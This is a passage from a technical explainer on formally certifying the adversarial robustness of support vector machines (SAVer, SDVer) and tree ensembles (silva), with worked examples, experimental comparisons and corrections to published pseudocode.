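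The one-versus-one scheme trains a separate machine for each pair of classes, so m classes require m(m − 1)/2 machines, or 45 for ten digits. The machine for 4 and 9 is trained only on fours and nines. Given a new picture, every machine votes for one of its two classes, and the class with the most votes wins. The Python library scikit-learn trains support vector machines this way, and so did Ranzato and Zanella in their experiments. If several classes tie for first place, the software needs a rule to choose one, such as taking the class with the lowest number, but SAVer counts every tied class as a possible answer.

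For a one-versus-rest model, a certifier can bound each class's score and check whether one class's lowest score exceeds every other class's highest score. This check can fail even when the model is stable. Ranzato and Zanella give an example with three classes and a region of only two inputs. The scores are 3, −1 and 2 for the first input and 1, −1 and 0.5 for the second, so the model predicts class 1 for both. But class 1's scores range from 1 to 3 and class 3's from 0.5 to 2, so the ranges overlap and the check fails.

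A certifier could avoid this loss, which they call unavoidable, by bounding the difference between two scores instead of bounding each score separately. In the example, class 1 leads class 3 by 1 and by 0.5, both positive. The difference between two linear scores is linear, so interval arithmetic finds its exact range over a box. Class 1 wins everywhere in the region exactly when its lead over every other class stays positive, so this check would be complete for linear one-versus-rest models.

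### Counting votes with intervals

For one-versus-one, SAVer analyses each pair over the whole perturbation region. The answer is one of the two labels or "don't know". SAVer then computes the lowest and highest number of votes that each label can receive. All labels start at [0, 0], and each pair changes the counts as follows:

- If the pair always votes for the same label, SAVer adds [1, 1] to that label and nothing to the other.
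- If the pair is undecided, SAVer adds [0, 1] to both labels.

SAVer drops a label if its highest count is below the lowest count of another label. If only one label is left, the model is stable. (A misprint in the paper's formula makes it compare each label with itself, but the proof uses the rule given here.)

Suppose there are three classes, class 3 beats both others throughout the region, and the pair 1–2 is undecided. Class 3 then has [2, 2] votes and the others have [0, 1], so SAVer certifies class 3. With m classes, a class that wins all its m − 1 pairs must win the vote, because every other class has lost at least one pair. For ten digits, it is enough for one digit to win its nine pairs, even if the other 36 are undecided.

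If the pair 2–3 is also undecided, class 3 has [1, 2] votes, class 2 has [0, 2] and class 1 has [0, 1]. All three labels remain possible because each class could get at least one vote, and no class is guaranteed more than one. With three or four classes, SAVer can certify a label only if it wins all its pairs. With five or more, it can sometimes certify a label that wins all but one of its pairs. For example, if A beats C, D and E but is undecided against B, A has at least three votes. If B loses to C, D and E, while C beats D, D beats E and E beats C, no other label has more than two.

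### A stable model with five possible labels

A certifier that is complete for each pair of classes can still be incomplete for the vote. Ranzato and Zanella show this with five classes and a region that contains only two inputs, x and x′. They assume that the certifier has the exact set of labels each pair can return.

| Pair | Winner on x | Winner on x′ | Over the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
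| 1–3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1–4 | 1 | 4 | undecided |
| 1–5 | 5 | 1 | undecided |
| 2–3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2–4 | 2 | 4 | undecided |
| 2–5 | 5 | 2 | undecided |
| 3–4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3–5 | 3 | 5 | undecided |
| 4–5 | 4 | 5 | undecided |

The votes are then:

| Label | Votes on x | Votes on x′ | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | [2, 4] |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | [1, 3] |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | [1, 2] |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | [0, 3] |
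| 5 | 2 | 2 | [0, 4] |

Label 1 wins on both inputs, so the model is stable. But the largest of the lowest counts is 2, and no label has a highest count below 2, so all five labels survive. (The paper lists only labels 1 and 5 as survivors, apparently because these two can reach four votes, but this does not follow from its own rule.)

A better way of counting the votes would not help. If the pair 1–4 votes for 4, as it does on x′, and every other pair votes as it does on x, each label gets two votes. Neither input produces this five-way tie, but the certifier cannot rule it out from the last column of the first table.

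The same holds for any number of classes. Suppose label j wins all its undecided pairs and label c loses all of its own. These outcomes never contradict each other, because in the pair j–c both mean a win for j. If j then has at least as many votes as c, c has no clear win, and a sound certifier given only the possible winners of each pair must allow for this combination. The loss of precision therefore comes not from the interval count but from analysing the pairs separately, which does not show whether any single input produces the combination.

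For a linear support vector machine that classifies ten digits, SAVer is complete for each of the 45 pairs of digits, and for every undecided pair it can construct an input that changes that pair's vote. But changing one vote may not change the winner, so SAVer can neither certify the image nor present an attack on it. Ranzato and Zanella say the main challenge for future work is to handle several classes more precisely, and ideally completely.

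### The experiments of 2019

Ranzato and Zanella tested SAVer on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which has the same size and format as MNIST but shows clothes, shoes and bags instead of digits. They trained support vector machines with linear, Gaussian and polynomial kernels (of degree 2, 3 and 9) on the first 1,000 to 60,000 training images. Fashion-MNIST is harder to classify: support vector machines average about 87% accuracy on it, compared with about 95% on MNIST. The attacker could change every pixel by up to ε, where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

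They first removed the test images that the model misclassified, from about 3% for Gaussian and polynomial kernels to 7% for the linear kernel. Every remaining image that SAVer proves stable is therefore also robust, but the percentages exclude the model's ordinary errors. If a model classifies 97% of the test images correctly and SAVer certifies all of those, the reported percentage is 100%, but the certified robustness on the whole test set is 97%.

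The Gaussian kernel had the highest percentage of certified images. Reduced affine forms, which track how the score depends on each pixel, certified considerably more images than plain intervals, though intervals helped in some cases. Interval analysis took a few milliseconds per image, and affine analysis took at most half a second.

SAVer certified fewer images when the model was trained on more examples. Ranzato and Zanella suggest that larger training sets lead to overfitting and make the model more sensitive to changes. But a larger training set also produces more support vectors, and with a nonlinear kernel, each one adds an approximation error to the affine result. The model could therefore be just as stable but harder to analyse. An attack search could help decide between these explanations, but the paper does not report one.

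Ranzato and Zanella also ran SAVer on the misclassified images, to see how often it could prove that the model gives the same wrong label throughout the region. It succeeded much less often than on correctly classified images, probably because misclassified images tend to lie near a boundary between classes, where a small change can produce yet another label. Ranzato and Zanella write that SAVer proved Fashion-MNIST to be less vulnerable than MNIST in this sense. A lower percentage of proofs does not establish this, because the true percentage for either collection may be higher than the percentage proved.

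In another experiment, the attacker could change each pixel in a frame around the picture's edge to any value from 0 to 1, but no other pixels. A frame two pixels wide covers 208 of the 784 pixels. The possible pictures still form a box, so SAVer can represent them exactly.

SAVer certified clearly fewer images against this attack on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST. Ranzato and Zanella attribute this to the image border, which digits leave mostly empty and clothes often reach. An empty border matters because a pixel that is 0 in every support vector adds nothing to any product xᵢ·x, so painting it cannot change the output of a linear or polynomial machine. With a Gaussian kernel, painting such a pixel multiplies the kernel values for all support vectors by the same factor. This moves their weighted sum towards 0 but cannot change its sign, so a pair's vote can change only because the score also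 contains the constant b.

### A tighter bound for nonlinear kernels

Results from a second certifier, SDVer, have since shown that SAVer misses some stable inputs. Liu, Gu and Qin (2023) presented SDVer in *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach*, and it handles machines with two classes. It sets the sign of the score so that the score is positive for the predicted label, then looks for the lowest score in the perturbation region. If that score is positive, the machine is stable.

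Computing the exact minimum can be very hard, so SDVer computes a lower bound by Lagrangian duality. This method replaces the equations that link the steps of a calculation with penalty terms, each weighted by an adjustable number called a multiplier. Every choice of multipliers gives a valid lower bound. SDVer repeatedly adjusts the multipliers to raise the bound and can stop as soon as the bound is positive.

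For a polynomial kernel, each multiplier is the slope of a straight line. The certifier subtracts this line from the power, bounds what is left, and then bounds the sum of all the lines over the region. Take again the polynomial from the comparison of intervals with affine forms,

f(x₁, x₂) = (1 + 2x₁ − x₂)² − ¼(2 + x₁ + x₂)²

with both features between −1 and 1. Its true minimum is −2.4. Let z = 1 + 2x₁ − x₂, which lies in [−2, 4], and u = 2 + x₁ + x₂, which lies in [0, 4]. With the slopes ½ for z and −1 for u, the polynomial becomes

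f = (z² − ½z) + (u − ¼u²) + (½z − u)

The first bracket is at least −0.0625 and the second at least 0. The third simplifies to −1.5 − 1.5x₂, which is at least −3. Adding these bounds gives f ≥ −3.0625.

Other slopes give the bounds that SAVer finds. The slopes 0 and 0 give the interval bound of −4, and the slopes 2 and −1 give the affine-form bound of −7. SAVer cannot prove that f + 3.5 is always positive, because its better lower bound for f + 3.5 is −4 + 3.5 = −0.5. The slopes ½ and −1 give a lower bound of 0.4375, which proves it. SAVer's two analyses fix the slopes in advance, whereas SDVer searches for good slopes for each input.

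For a Gaussian kernel, Liu and colleagues write the support vector machine as a small neural network with two hidden layers. The first layer squares the differences between the input and the support vectors, and the second applies the exponential. Each layer has its own multipliers.

The comparison of SDVer with SAVer used four two-class problems and the first 100 test images for each. The MNIST problems were 0 against 1, which look different, and 4 against 9, which look similar. The Fashion-MNIST problems were ankle boots against bags and shirts against coats. Both certifiers certified the same percentages of images for linear kernels. SDVer certified as many or slightly more for polynomial kernels, and clearly more for Gaussian kernels on all four problems. Both methods are sound, so any image that only SDVer certified is in fact stable, and SAVer's percentages for Gaussian kernels partly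 reflect its own imprecision.

SDVer may take up to about ten million steps per input, and Liu and colleagues concede that it is no faster than SAVer. They leave machines with more than two classes to future work. If SDVer analysed each pair of classes separately and SAVer's rule then counted the votes, tighter bounds would leave fewer pairs undecided, but the loss in the five-class example would remain.

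### The comparison with neural networks

Ranzato and Zanella also compared SAVer with DeepPoly, a certifier for neural networks. They took two networks from the paper on DeepPoly. One had ordinary training. The other had adversarial training, which uses training inputs that an attack has altered in order to make the network more robust. All models faced the first 100 MNIST test images. These are the percentages of images that the certifiers proved robust:

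| ε | SAVer, Gaussian | SAVer, polynomial of degree 9 | DeepPoly, ordinary training | DeepPoly, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.010 | 100 | 98.9 | 95 | 98 |
| 0.015 | 100 | 98.9 | 75 | 97 |
| 0.020 | 100 | 97.8 | 50 | 95 |
| 0.025 | 100 | 97.8 | 25 | 92 |
| 0.030 | 100 | 96.7 | 10 | 80 |

An ε of 0.03 is about eight of the 255 brightness steps. At this radius, SAVer certified every image for the Gaussian machine, while DeepPoly certified 80% for the network with adversarial training and 10% for the other network. Ranzato and Zanella conclude that support vector machines can be proved more robust than the network with adversarial training, even though the machines had no such training.

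Rounding errors aside, the result for the Gaussian machine proves that no change of up to 0.03 per pixel alters its prediction on any of these images. The figures for the networks are only lower bounds, because some of the images that DeepPoly did not certify may be stable. DeepPoly's approximation errors can grow from layer to layer, while a support vector machine computes one weighted sum. Showing that the network is less robust than the machine would require finding real attacks on the network.

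The sample is also small. The percentages for the polynomial machine are consistent with a base of 90 to 92 images, so 96.7% means SAVer failed on three of them. The machine presumably misclassified the other eight to ten images. For the Gaussian machine, even a perfect result on about 100 images is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3% on similar ones. The network percentages are approximate because Ranzato and Zanella read them off charts.

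Two networks are also too few to represent all networks, since the gap between 80% and 10% in the last row suggests that architecture and training matter a great deal. MNIST is also an easy task on which simple models already do well. The comparison therefore supports only the claim that, with the certifiers of 2019, these two support vector machines were easier to certify on MNIST than these two networks.

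### What attacks on kernel machines have found

On the attack side of the comparison, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) attacked both kernel machines and neural networks in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*. A kernel machine predicts with a weighted sum of comparisons between the input and training points. Support vector machines are one kind. Kernel ridge regression and kernel logistic regression are others, and they find the weights by minimising different measures of error.

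Yadav and colleagues used Fashion-MNIST, two other MNIST-style datasets, and some harder image and tabular data. Their main attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which the model's error grows fastest. Some models have misleading gradients, which make them appear more robust to such attacks than they are. To check for this, they also ran an attack that uses only the model's outputs, and found no sign of the problem in their ordinary kernel machines.

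As ε grew, kernel machines lost accuracy more slowly than ordinarily trained networks on the three MNIST-style collections. The gap reached 40 percentage points with ten classes and 70 points on some two-class problems. Support vector machines with Gaussian kernels or the related Laplacian kernel also did better than these networks. These results, from a different method and different models, support the direction of the DeepPoly comparison.

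The advantage is less clear against networks with adversarial training. Yadav and colleagues report these accuracies under attack on KMNIST, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters, when every pixel could change by 40 of 255 brightness steps, or about 0.157:

| Model | Accuracy under attack % |
|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel logistic regression | 73.4 |
| Convolutional network with adversarial training | 28.0 |
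| Fully connected network with adversarial training | 20.1 |
| Gaussian support vector machine | 16.2 |
| Gaussian kernel ridge regression | 12.5 |

The support vector machine did worse than both networks here, although the networks had been trained only against changes of 16 steps. Kernel logistic regression did far better, but it was less accurate on unaltered images than almost all the other models. All three kernel models use the same Gaussian kernel, so the kernel alone does not make a model robust at this radius.

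Robustness also depends on the kernel's settings, so a claim about "Gaussian support vector machines" means little unless those settings are given. Yadav and colleagues found that models became more robust with less smooth kernels and with shorter length scales, which make similarity fall faster with distance. They recount that a 2021 master's thesis by T. T. Wang had found support vector machines with linear and Gaussian kernels not to be robust, and that Han and Rubinstein had made Gaussian machines much harder to attack by carefully reducing the kernel's smoothness.

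On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, kernel machines beat fully connected networks by at most 4 points in four of five two-class problems. A small convolutional network did about as well as the kernel machines when the Euclidean size of the change was limited, and better when the change to each pixel was limited. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that they studied mostly simple data, and that attacks designed for networks may overestimate the robustness of kernel machines, though they consider this unlikely.

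They provide no certificates, and their experiments include neither SAVer nor SDVer. Without attack results and certificates for the same trained models, it is hard to tell how much of SAVer's shortfall at larger radii comes from the models and how much from the certifier.

### Which tools still work

SAVer's code is public, but it no longer appears to be under active development, according to *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025). CAISAR is an open-source platform on which users state a property once and pass it to one of several certifiers, including SAVer. SAVer can check only robustness, but CAISAR's language can express other properties, such as a limit on how far the outputs of two models may differ.

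CAISAR can also check support vector machines without SAVer. It rewrites the model as a graph of neural network operations, which a neural network certifier can then analyse. The first part of the graph computes the kernel, the second chooses between the classes in each pair, and the last adds up the votes. CAISAR can translate linear, polynomial and Gaussian kernels.

Alberti and colleagues tested this translation on ten images, using a linear MNIST model from SAVer's developers. PyRAT, a certifier for neural networks, gave the same results as SAVer on all ten. Eight were robust, and the table lists the other two as invalid. For SAVer, "invalid" may mean only that it found no proof of robustness, because an undecided vote among ten classes does not establish that an attack exists.

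SAVer took 35 to 53 milliseconds per image, and PyRAT took 18.6 to 22.0 seconds. Alberti and colleagues describe the difference as about two orders of magnitude, but by their timings PyRAT was 350 to 550 times slower. At about 20 seconds per image, PyRAT would take more than two days to process the 10,000 MNIST test images on one machine, while SAVer would take less than ten minutes.

The agreement is some evidence that both programs handle linear models and voting correctly, since they compute their answers differently. It does not test SAVer's affine analysis, which only nonlinear kernels need.

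## Why can tree ensembles be certified exactly?

The output of a tree ensemble changes in steps because it depends only on which leaf the input reaches in each tree. Finitely many trees with finitely many leaves allow only finitely many combinations of leaves, so a certifier that finds every combination occurring in the perturbation region, and the label each one gives, can determine exactly which labels are possible. Ranzato and Zanella built silva on this idea, and it splits the region into smaller boxes only where a quicker analysis cannot determine the label. The score of a support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel, by contrast, varies continuously over the region, and SAVer can only enclose it in a range that may be too wide.

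### Each leaf is a box

The test "feature i is at most k" compares one feature with one number, so it cuts a box into two smaller boxes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, use this to compute the boxes of all leaves in a single walk through the tree. The root's box is the whole input space. At each test, both children inherit the parent's box with one bound changed:

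- In the left child, where the test holds, the upper bound of feature i becomes k, unless it was already lower.
- In the right child, where the test fails, the lower bound of feature i becomes k, unless it was already higher.

For example, if a path requires x₁ ≤ 3 and x₂ > 5 and then adds the condition x₁ ≤ 2, the upper bound of x₁ drops from 3 to 2.

An L∞ ball is also a box, so silva can decide without error whether a leaf is reachable. It intersects the leaf's box with the perturbation region, one feature at a time. If the two intervals overlap in every feature, taking a value from each overlap gives an input that lies in the region and reaches the leaf. If the intervals of even one feature do not overlap, no such input exists.

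A single tree can be certified exactly by finding the leaves that inputs in the region can reach, because the labels of these leaves are exactly the labels that the tree gives to those inputs. Chen and colleagues also compute the exact radius up to which a single tree is stable. For each leaf whose label differs from the one the tree gives x, they measure how far each feature of x must move to enter the leaf's box and take the largest of these distances. The radius is the smallest result among these leaves.

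### What separate bounds lose

Each leaf in an ensemble stores a score for each label, or a single score if there are only two classes. If the trees vote, the leaf stores 1 for the label it predicts and 0 for the others. The quickest way to bound the total score is to find the lowest and highest scores among each tree's reachable leaves, then add up the lowest scores and the highest scores separately across the trees.

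Take the input x = (0.5, 0.5) and ε = 0.2, so both features range over [0.3, 0.7]. The ensemble has three trees with one test each, and it returns "+" if the sum of their scores is positive and "−" otherwise.

| Tree | Test | Score if the test holds | Score if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | x₁ ≤ 0.4 | −1 | +2 |
| T2 | x₁ ≤ 0.4 | +2 | −1 |
| T3 | x₂ ≤ 0.6 | +1 | +0.5 |

The input x itself scores 2 − 1 + 1 = 2, so its label is "+". All six leaves are reachable. The three trees have separate ranges of [−1, 2], [−1, 2] and [0.5, 1]. These sum to [−1.5, 5], which includes both negative and positive scores, so the label is undecided.

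No input has a score of −1.5, because T1 and T2 would both have to contribute −1, which requires x₁ to be at most 0.4 and also greater than 0.4. Splitting the region at x₁ = 0.4 rules out this combination. On the left side, T1 gives −1 and T2 gives +2, so the sum is at least −1 + 2 + 0.5 = 1.5. On the right side, the sum is at least 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The sum is positive on both sides, so the ensemble is stable.

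When each leaf has a single score, bounding each tree separately can lose precision only if trees share a feature. If no two trees test the same feature, an attacker can bring every tree to its lowest score at once, because features vary independently within an L∞ ball. Some input in the ball therefore attains the sum of the lowest scores.

Trees with a single test, called decision stumps, always allow an exact calculation of this kind. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) explain in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* that one can group the stumps by feature, find the lowest total for each feature and add these minimums. In the example, T1 and T2 together contribute 1 whatever the value of x₁, and T3 contributes at least 0.5, so the true minimum is 1.5. Deeper trees test several features each, so their scores cannot be separated by feature.

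With several labels, the analysis of even a single tree can lose precision, for the same reason as with a one-versus-rest support vector machine. Suppose a tree has two reachable leaves, which give three labels the scores (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.35, 0.33, 0.32). Label 1 wins in both leaves, but its range [0.35, 0.5] overlaps label 2's range [0.33, 0.4]. Chen and colleagues avoid this loss by bounding the difference between two labels' scores, which for labels 1 and 2 is 0.1 in one leaf and 0.02 in the other.

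### Merging trees

Chen and colleagues tighten the bounds by merging trees instead of splitting the region. They take the reachable leaves of a few trees, list the combinations of one leaf per tree that can occur together, and treat each combination as a leaf of a larger tree. In the example, only two of the four leaf pairs from T1 and T2 can occur together, and each totals 1. Adding the range of T3 gives the exact bounds, [1.5, 2].

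To tell which combinations can occur, they use the fact that if every two boxes in a collection overlap, all of them share a point. For each feature, the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound come from at most two of the boxes. Since those two overlap, some value between the bounds lies in every box's interval for that feature.

The leaves form a graph in which two leaves are connected if their boxes overlap. A set of one leaf from each tree, all connected to each other, corresponds to exactly one way the ensemble can respond to an input. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) calls such a set an output configuration.

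Merging all the trees gives the exact answer, while merging only some gives a sound but possibly loose bound. On a 20-tree gradient boosted model for a diabetes dataset, Chen and colleagues found that the bound approached the exact value as they merged more trees.

### How silva refines the region

silva starts from the region and splits it along the boxes of one tree after another. Let ℓ be the label of x, and assume that the model gives x only one label. With two repairs to the published pseudocode, which come further below, the algorithm is:

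1. Start with a single part, the whole perturbation region.
2. Take the next tree. For each part, find the reachable leaves of every tree in the ensemble, add up their score ranges and list the labels that can still win.
3. If a part's list does not contain ℓ, stop. The model is not stable, and every input in this part is a counterexample.
4. If ℓ is the only label on the list, keep the part as it is.
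5. If the list contains ℓ and other labels, intersect the part with the box of each reachable leaf of the current tree, and replace the part with these smaller boxes.
6. If ℓ was the only label on every list, stop. The model is stable. Otherwise, go back to step 2 with the next tree.
7. When no trees are left, list the possible labels of every remaining part once more. The model is stable if ℓ is the only label on every list. Otherwise, any part with a different list consists of counterexamples.

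With one number changed, the example shows how silva finds an attack. T2 now gives +0.3 instead of +2 when x₁ ≤ 0.4, but the input x still scores 2.

The separate ranges now add up to [−1.5, 3.3], so silva splits the region along the leaves of T1, at x₁ = 0.4. The right part has scores in [1.5, 2] and needs no further splitting. The left part has scores from −1 + 0.3 + 0.5 = −0.2 to −1 + 0.3 + 1 = 0.3, so both labels remain possible. T2 tests the same threshold as T1, so it does not divide this part further. T3 divides it at x₂ = 0.6. The final check gives a score of 0.3 where x₂ ≤ 0.6 and −0.2 where x₂ > 0.6.

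The failing part is the box with x₁ in [0.3, 0.4] and x₂ in (0.6, 0.7]. Every input in it has the label "−", including (0.39, 0.61), which is only 0.11 away from x in each feature. These are the scores of all leaf combinations that occur in the region, before and after the change to T2:

| x₁ | x₂ | Score with the original T2 | Score with the changed T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.3, 0.4] | [0.3, 0.6] | 2 | 0.3 |
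| [0.3, 0.4] | (0.6, 0.7] | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| (0.4, 0.7] | [0.3, 0.6] | 2 | 2 |
| (0.4, 0.7] | (0.6, 0.7] | 1.5 | 1.5 |

silva certified the original ensemble with two parts and did not need all four. The order of the trees can change this number but not the verdict. Had silva started with T3, it would have split the region at x₂ = 0.6, found both halves undecided, and split each of them at x₁ = 0.4.

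*Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (Ranzato, Urban and Zanella, 2021) describes the same procedure as stacking the trees. Each leaf of one tree becomes the root of the next, so the forest becomes one very large tree. A path through it collects the tests of all the trees it passes. The number of leaves multiplies with each tree, so silva does not build the large tree completely. It first explores the parts that a rule estimates are most likely to contain a counterexample. This order saves time only if the model is unstable, since a proof of stability has to cover every part.

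Users of the certifier's public code on GitHub, abstract-machine-learning's *Silva* (2019), can export one box of counterexamples for each unstable input, according to its README. Ranzato and Zanella drew their altered picture of a 7, which was classified as a tie between 2 and 7, at random from such a box. A box is more informative than a single attack because it shows how far each feature can vary while the attack still works.

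### Why the verdict is correct

The analysis is sound because the parts always cover the whole region. When silva splits a part along a tree, each input in that part reaches some leaf. That leaf is therefore reachable, so the input lies in one of the new, smaller parts. silva answers "stable" only if each part's list of possible labels contains only ℓ. Since the lists never omit a possible label, every input in the region then has the label ℓ.

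The answer "not stable" is also reliable. In step 3, the list contains every label that the model gives to inputs in the part, and ℓ is not among them. The part is not empty, because silva keeps only leaves whose boxes overlap with it, so it contains at least one attack. By step 7, silva has split each undecided part along every tree, so all inputs in such a part reach the same leaf in each tree and have the same scores. Each range is then a single number, and the list of labels is exact.

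The algorithm always terminates, because it goes through each tree at most once and replaces each part with at most as many new parts as the tree has leaves. With K trees of n leaves each, there are never more than nᴷ parts. The algorithm can still take a long time, so silva lets the user set a time limit for each input and returns "don't know" when the time runs out.

Together these arguments prove Ranzato and Zanella's completeness theorem. If the abstract domain represents every test in the ensemble exactly, silva returns "stable" for a description a if and only if the ensemble is stable on γ(a), the set that a represents. For this result to apply exactly to the attacker, γ(a) must also equal the perturbation region P(x). Boxes meet both conditions when each test uses a single feature and the perturbation region is an L∞ ball.

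Rounding is also less of a problem for tree ensembles than for support vector machines. Comparing a feature with a stored threshold involves no rounding, but adding the leaf scores does, and this can decide the label when the scores are nearly tied. Once silva has narrowed each tree to a single leaf, however, a certifier can add the same scores in the same order and precision as the model and get the same result.

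### Two repairs to the published pseudocode

The algorithm in the silva paper differs from the one above in two places, and as printed it is not complete.

When splitting an undecided part, the printed pseudocode replaces it with the whole boxes of the reachable leaves, but it should use the intersections of these boxes with the part. In the changed example, the part with x₁ ≤ 0.4 would be replaced by the two boxes of T3, x₂ ≤ 0.6 and x₂ > 0.6, with no limit on x₁. silva would lose the earlier split at 0.4, and both boxes would be undecided again. The new boxes can also extend beyond the perturbation region, so later steps may report a counterexample that the attacker cannot use. The intersection is clearly intended, because a comment in the pseudocode requires the parts to form a partition of the region that refines the previous one.

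The other repair is to step 7. The printed version bases its final verdict on lists of labels computed before it splits along the last tree, and never checks the resulting parts. For example, suppose an ensemble has a single tree with the leaf scores (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.35, 0.33, 0.32). The score ranges of labels 1 and 2 overlap, so both labels are on the list for the whole region. The printed algorithm then separates the two leaves, has no trees left and returns "not stable" because the old list has two labels. Checking the two parts would have shown that label 1 wins in both.

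When a model uses a single score for two classes, the old lists already give the right verdict, provided that silva intersects the parts correctly. This is because only the last tree still has a range at that point, and some input reaches each end of it. In the changed example, the printed version would correctly return "not stable", but it would not find the box where the model fails.

Neither mistake can lead to a false proof of stability, because in both cases the parts still cover the region and the lists still contain every possible label. The mistakes only cause false alarms and missing counterexamples. Both are in the pseudocode, and the theorem holds for the repaired version.

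### Open and closed boxes

To represent the tests exactly, the domain has to record whether each bound belongs to its interval. The test x₁ ≤ 0.4 sends 0.4 to the left, so the right leaf covers x₁ > 0.4. A domain with only closed intervals would have to describe the right leaf as x₁ ≥ 0.4, which wrongly includes 0.4.

This would make the proof fail for the original example. The left part, x₁ in [0.3, 0.4], would overlap the right leaf of T2 at x₁ = 0.4. A certifier would then combine the −1 of T1 with the −1 of T2 and find a total as low as −1.5 on this edge, where the true total is at least 1.5. silva therefore uses boxes whose sides can each be open or closed.

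### Tests on several features

Some training methods produce trees whose tests combine features, such as x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. Such a test has a slanted boundary, so it splits a box into two pieces that are not boxes.

Suppose that two trees both use this test on the region where x₁ and x₂ range over [0.3, 0.7]. The first gives −1 if the test holds and +2 if it fails, and the second gives +2 and −1, so the sum is always 1. The boundary cuts the square into two triangles along its diagonal, and the smallest box around either triangle is the whole square. However often a certifier that uses boxes splits, all leaves remain reachable and the bounds stay at [−2, 4]. The analysis is still sound, but after the last tree the certifier has to return "don't know" instead of "not stable".

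Octagons solve this problem because they can bound the sum or difference of any two features. Miné's *The Octagon Abstract Domain* defines them by constraints of the form ±x ± y ≤ c, which describe each triangle exactly. The part where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 does not overlap with the leaf where x₁ + x₂ > 1, so the certifier finds that the sum is 1 on both sides. Ranzato and Zanella note that octagons are complete for tests of the form ±xᵢ ± xⱼ ≤ k. This holds exactly only if the domain can also express the strict inequality in the branch where the test fails, for the same reason that silva needs open boxes.

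Ranzato and Zanella suggest octahedra for tests on the sum of more than two features. Tests with arbitrary weights, such as 2x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ k, need general polyhedra.

More expressive domains need more memory and time. A box needs two bounds per feature. According to Miné, octagons need memory that grows with the square of the number of features, and each operation takes time that grows with the cube. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST picture, the cube is about 480 million. The silva paper proves completeness for any domain that represents the tests exactly, but its experiments use only boxes, and the README lists only intervals and boxes.

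### Boxes that contain impossible inputs

A certifier can also raise false alarms if the perturbation region is not a box. It must then enclose the region in a box, and the counterexamples it finds may lie outside the original region.

One-hot encoding, which is common for categorical features such as colour, represents white as (1, 0) and black as (0, 1). If the attacker may change the colour, the box must contain both points, and the smallest one that does is the square [0, 1] × [0, 1]. This square also contains (0, 0), which represents an object with no colour.

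Suppose one tree gives +2 to white objects and −1 to all others, and a second tree gives +2 to black objects and −1 to all others. White and black objects both score 1, so changing the colour cannot change the label. But the total at (0, 0) is −2, so silva would report an attack that corresponds to no real object.

Ranzato, Urban and Zanella solve this with a second domain, which requires each encoded number to be 0 or 1 and the numbers to add up to 1. They combine it with boxes for the numerical features. Their example of a false alarm does not quite work. Its two trees tie at (0, 0), which is not a valid encoding, but both trees vote for one label on white and the other label on black. Changing the colour therefore changes the prediction, so the alarm is justified.

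Features that take only whole-number values can cause the same problem. A pixel in an MNIST picture has a brightness such as 126 or 127, but a box also includes all the values in between. If one tree tests whether a pixel is at most 126 and another tests whether it is at most 126.5, the box between the two thresholds contains no whole number. A certifier that treats brightness as a real number could find a counterexample there that is not a valid picture. It can avoid such counterexamples by rounding the bounds of each box inwards to whole numbers and discarding the boxes that become empty. Even without rounding, a proof of stability is valid, because it covers all the possible inputs as well as some impossible ones.

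### Euclidean balls and other distances

Analysing the box that encloses a Euclidean ball is sound but not complete, as with linear classifiers, because the attacker cannot reach the box's corners.

In the changed example, the ensemble fails only where x₁ ≤ 0.4 and x₂ > 0.6. Suppose the attacker can move x by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.12. The enclosing box runs from 0.38 to 0.62 in both features and contains (0.39, 0.61), which has the label "−", but the attacker cannot reach this point because it is about 0.156 from x. silva would correctly report that the model is not stable on the box, but this does not show whether the model is stable on the ball.

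The distance from a point to a leaf's box resolves this. Wang and colleagues find the nearest point z of the box one feature at a time:

- If xᵢ lies within the box's bounds for feature i, then zᵢ = xᵢ.
- If xᵢ is below the lower bound, zᵢ is the lower bound.
- If xᵢ is above the upper bound, zᵢ is the upper bound.

The distance is the length of z − x in whichever norm defines the attacker's budget. The ball reaches the box if and only if this distance is at most ε. (If the nearest point lies on an open side of the box, the distance must be strictly less than ε.) For the failing box in the example, the nearest point to (0.5, 0.5) is (0.4, 0.6), and the distances are:

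| Norm | What the attacker's budget limits | Distance to the failing box |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | the largest change to any feature | 0.1 |
| L2 (Euclidean) | the straight-line distance | about 0.141 |
| L1 | the sum of all changes | 0.2 |
| L0 | the number of changed features | 2 |

Since the ensemble fails nowhere else, these are also its exact stability radii around x. It is stable for a budget of 0.12 in the Euclidean norm but not in the L∞ norm. It also withstands any change to a single feature, however large, because an attack has to change both features.

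With a Euclidean budget, the certifier must intersect the boxes of different trees before it measures the distance. A change of about 0.1 is enough to meet either of the tests behind the failing box, so a budget of 0.12 covers each one alone. The two boxes x₁ ≤ 0.4 and x₂ > 0.6 also overlap, but reaching both at once takes a budget of more than 0.141. Checking pairs of boxes, which was sufficient for L∞ balls, is therefore not sufficient here, so Wang and colleagues also check the distance to the intersection of all the leaves in a combination.

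The same check would make silva's refinement complete for Euclidean balls. The tool could start from the enclosing box, split it as usual and discard every part that lies farther than ε from x. Each remaining part would contain an input within ε of x, and after the last tree its label would be exact. This may take more work than for an L∞ ball, because the distance limit applies to all features jointly, even those that no two trees share.

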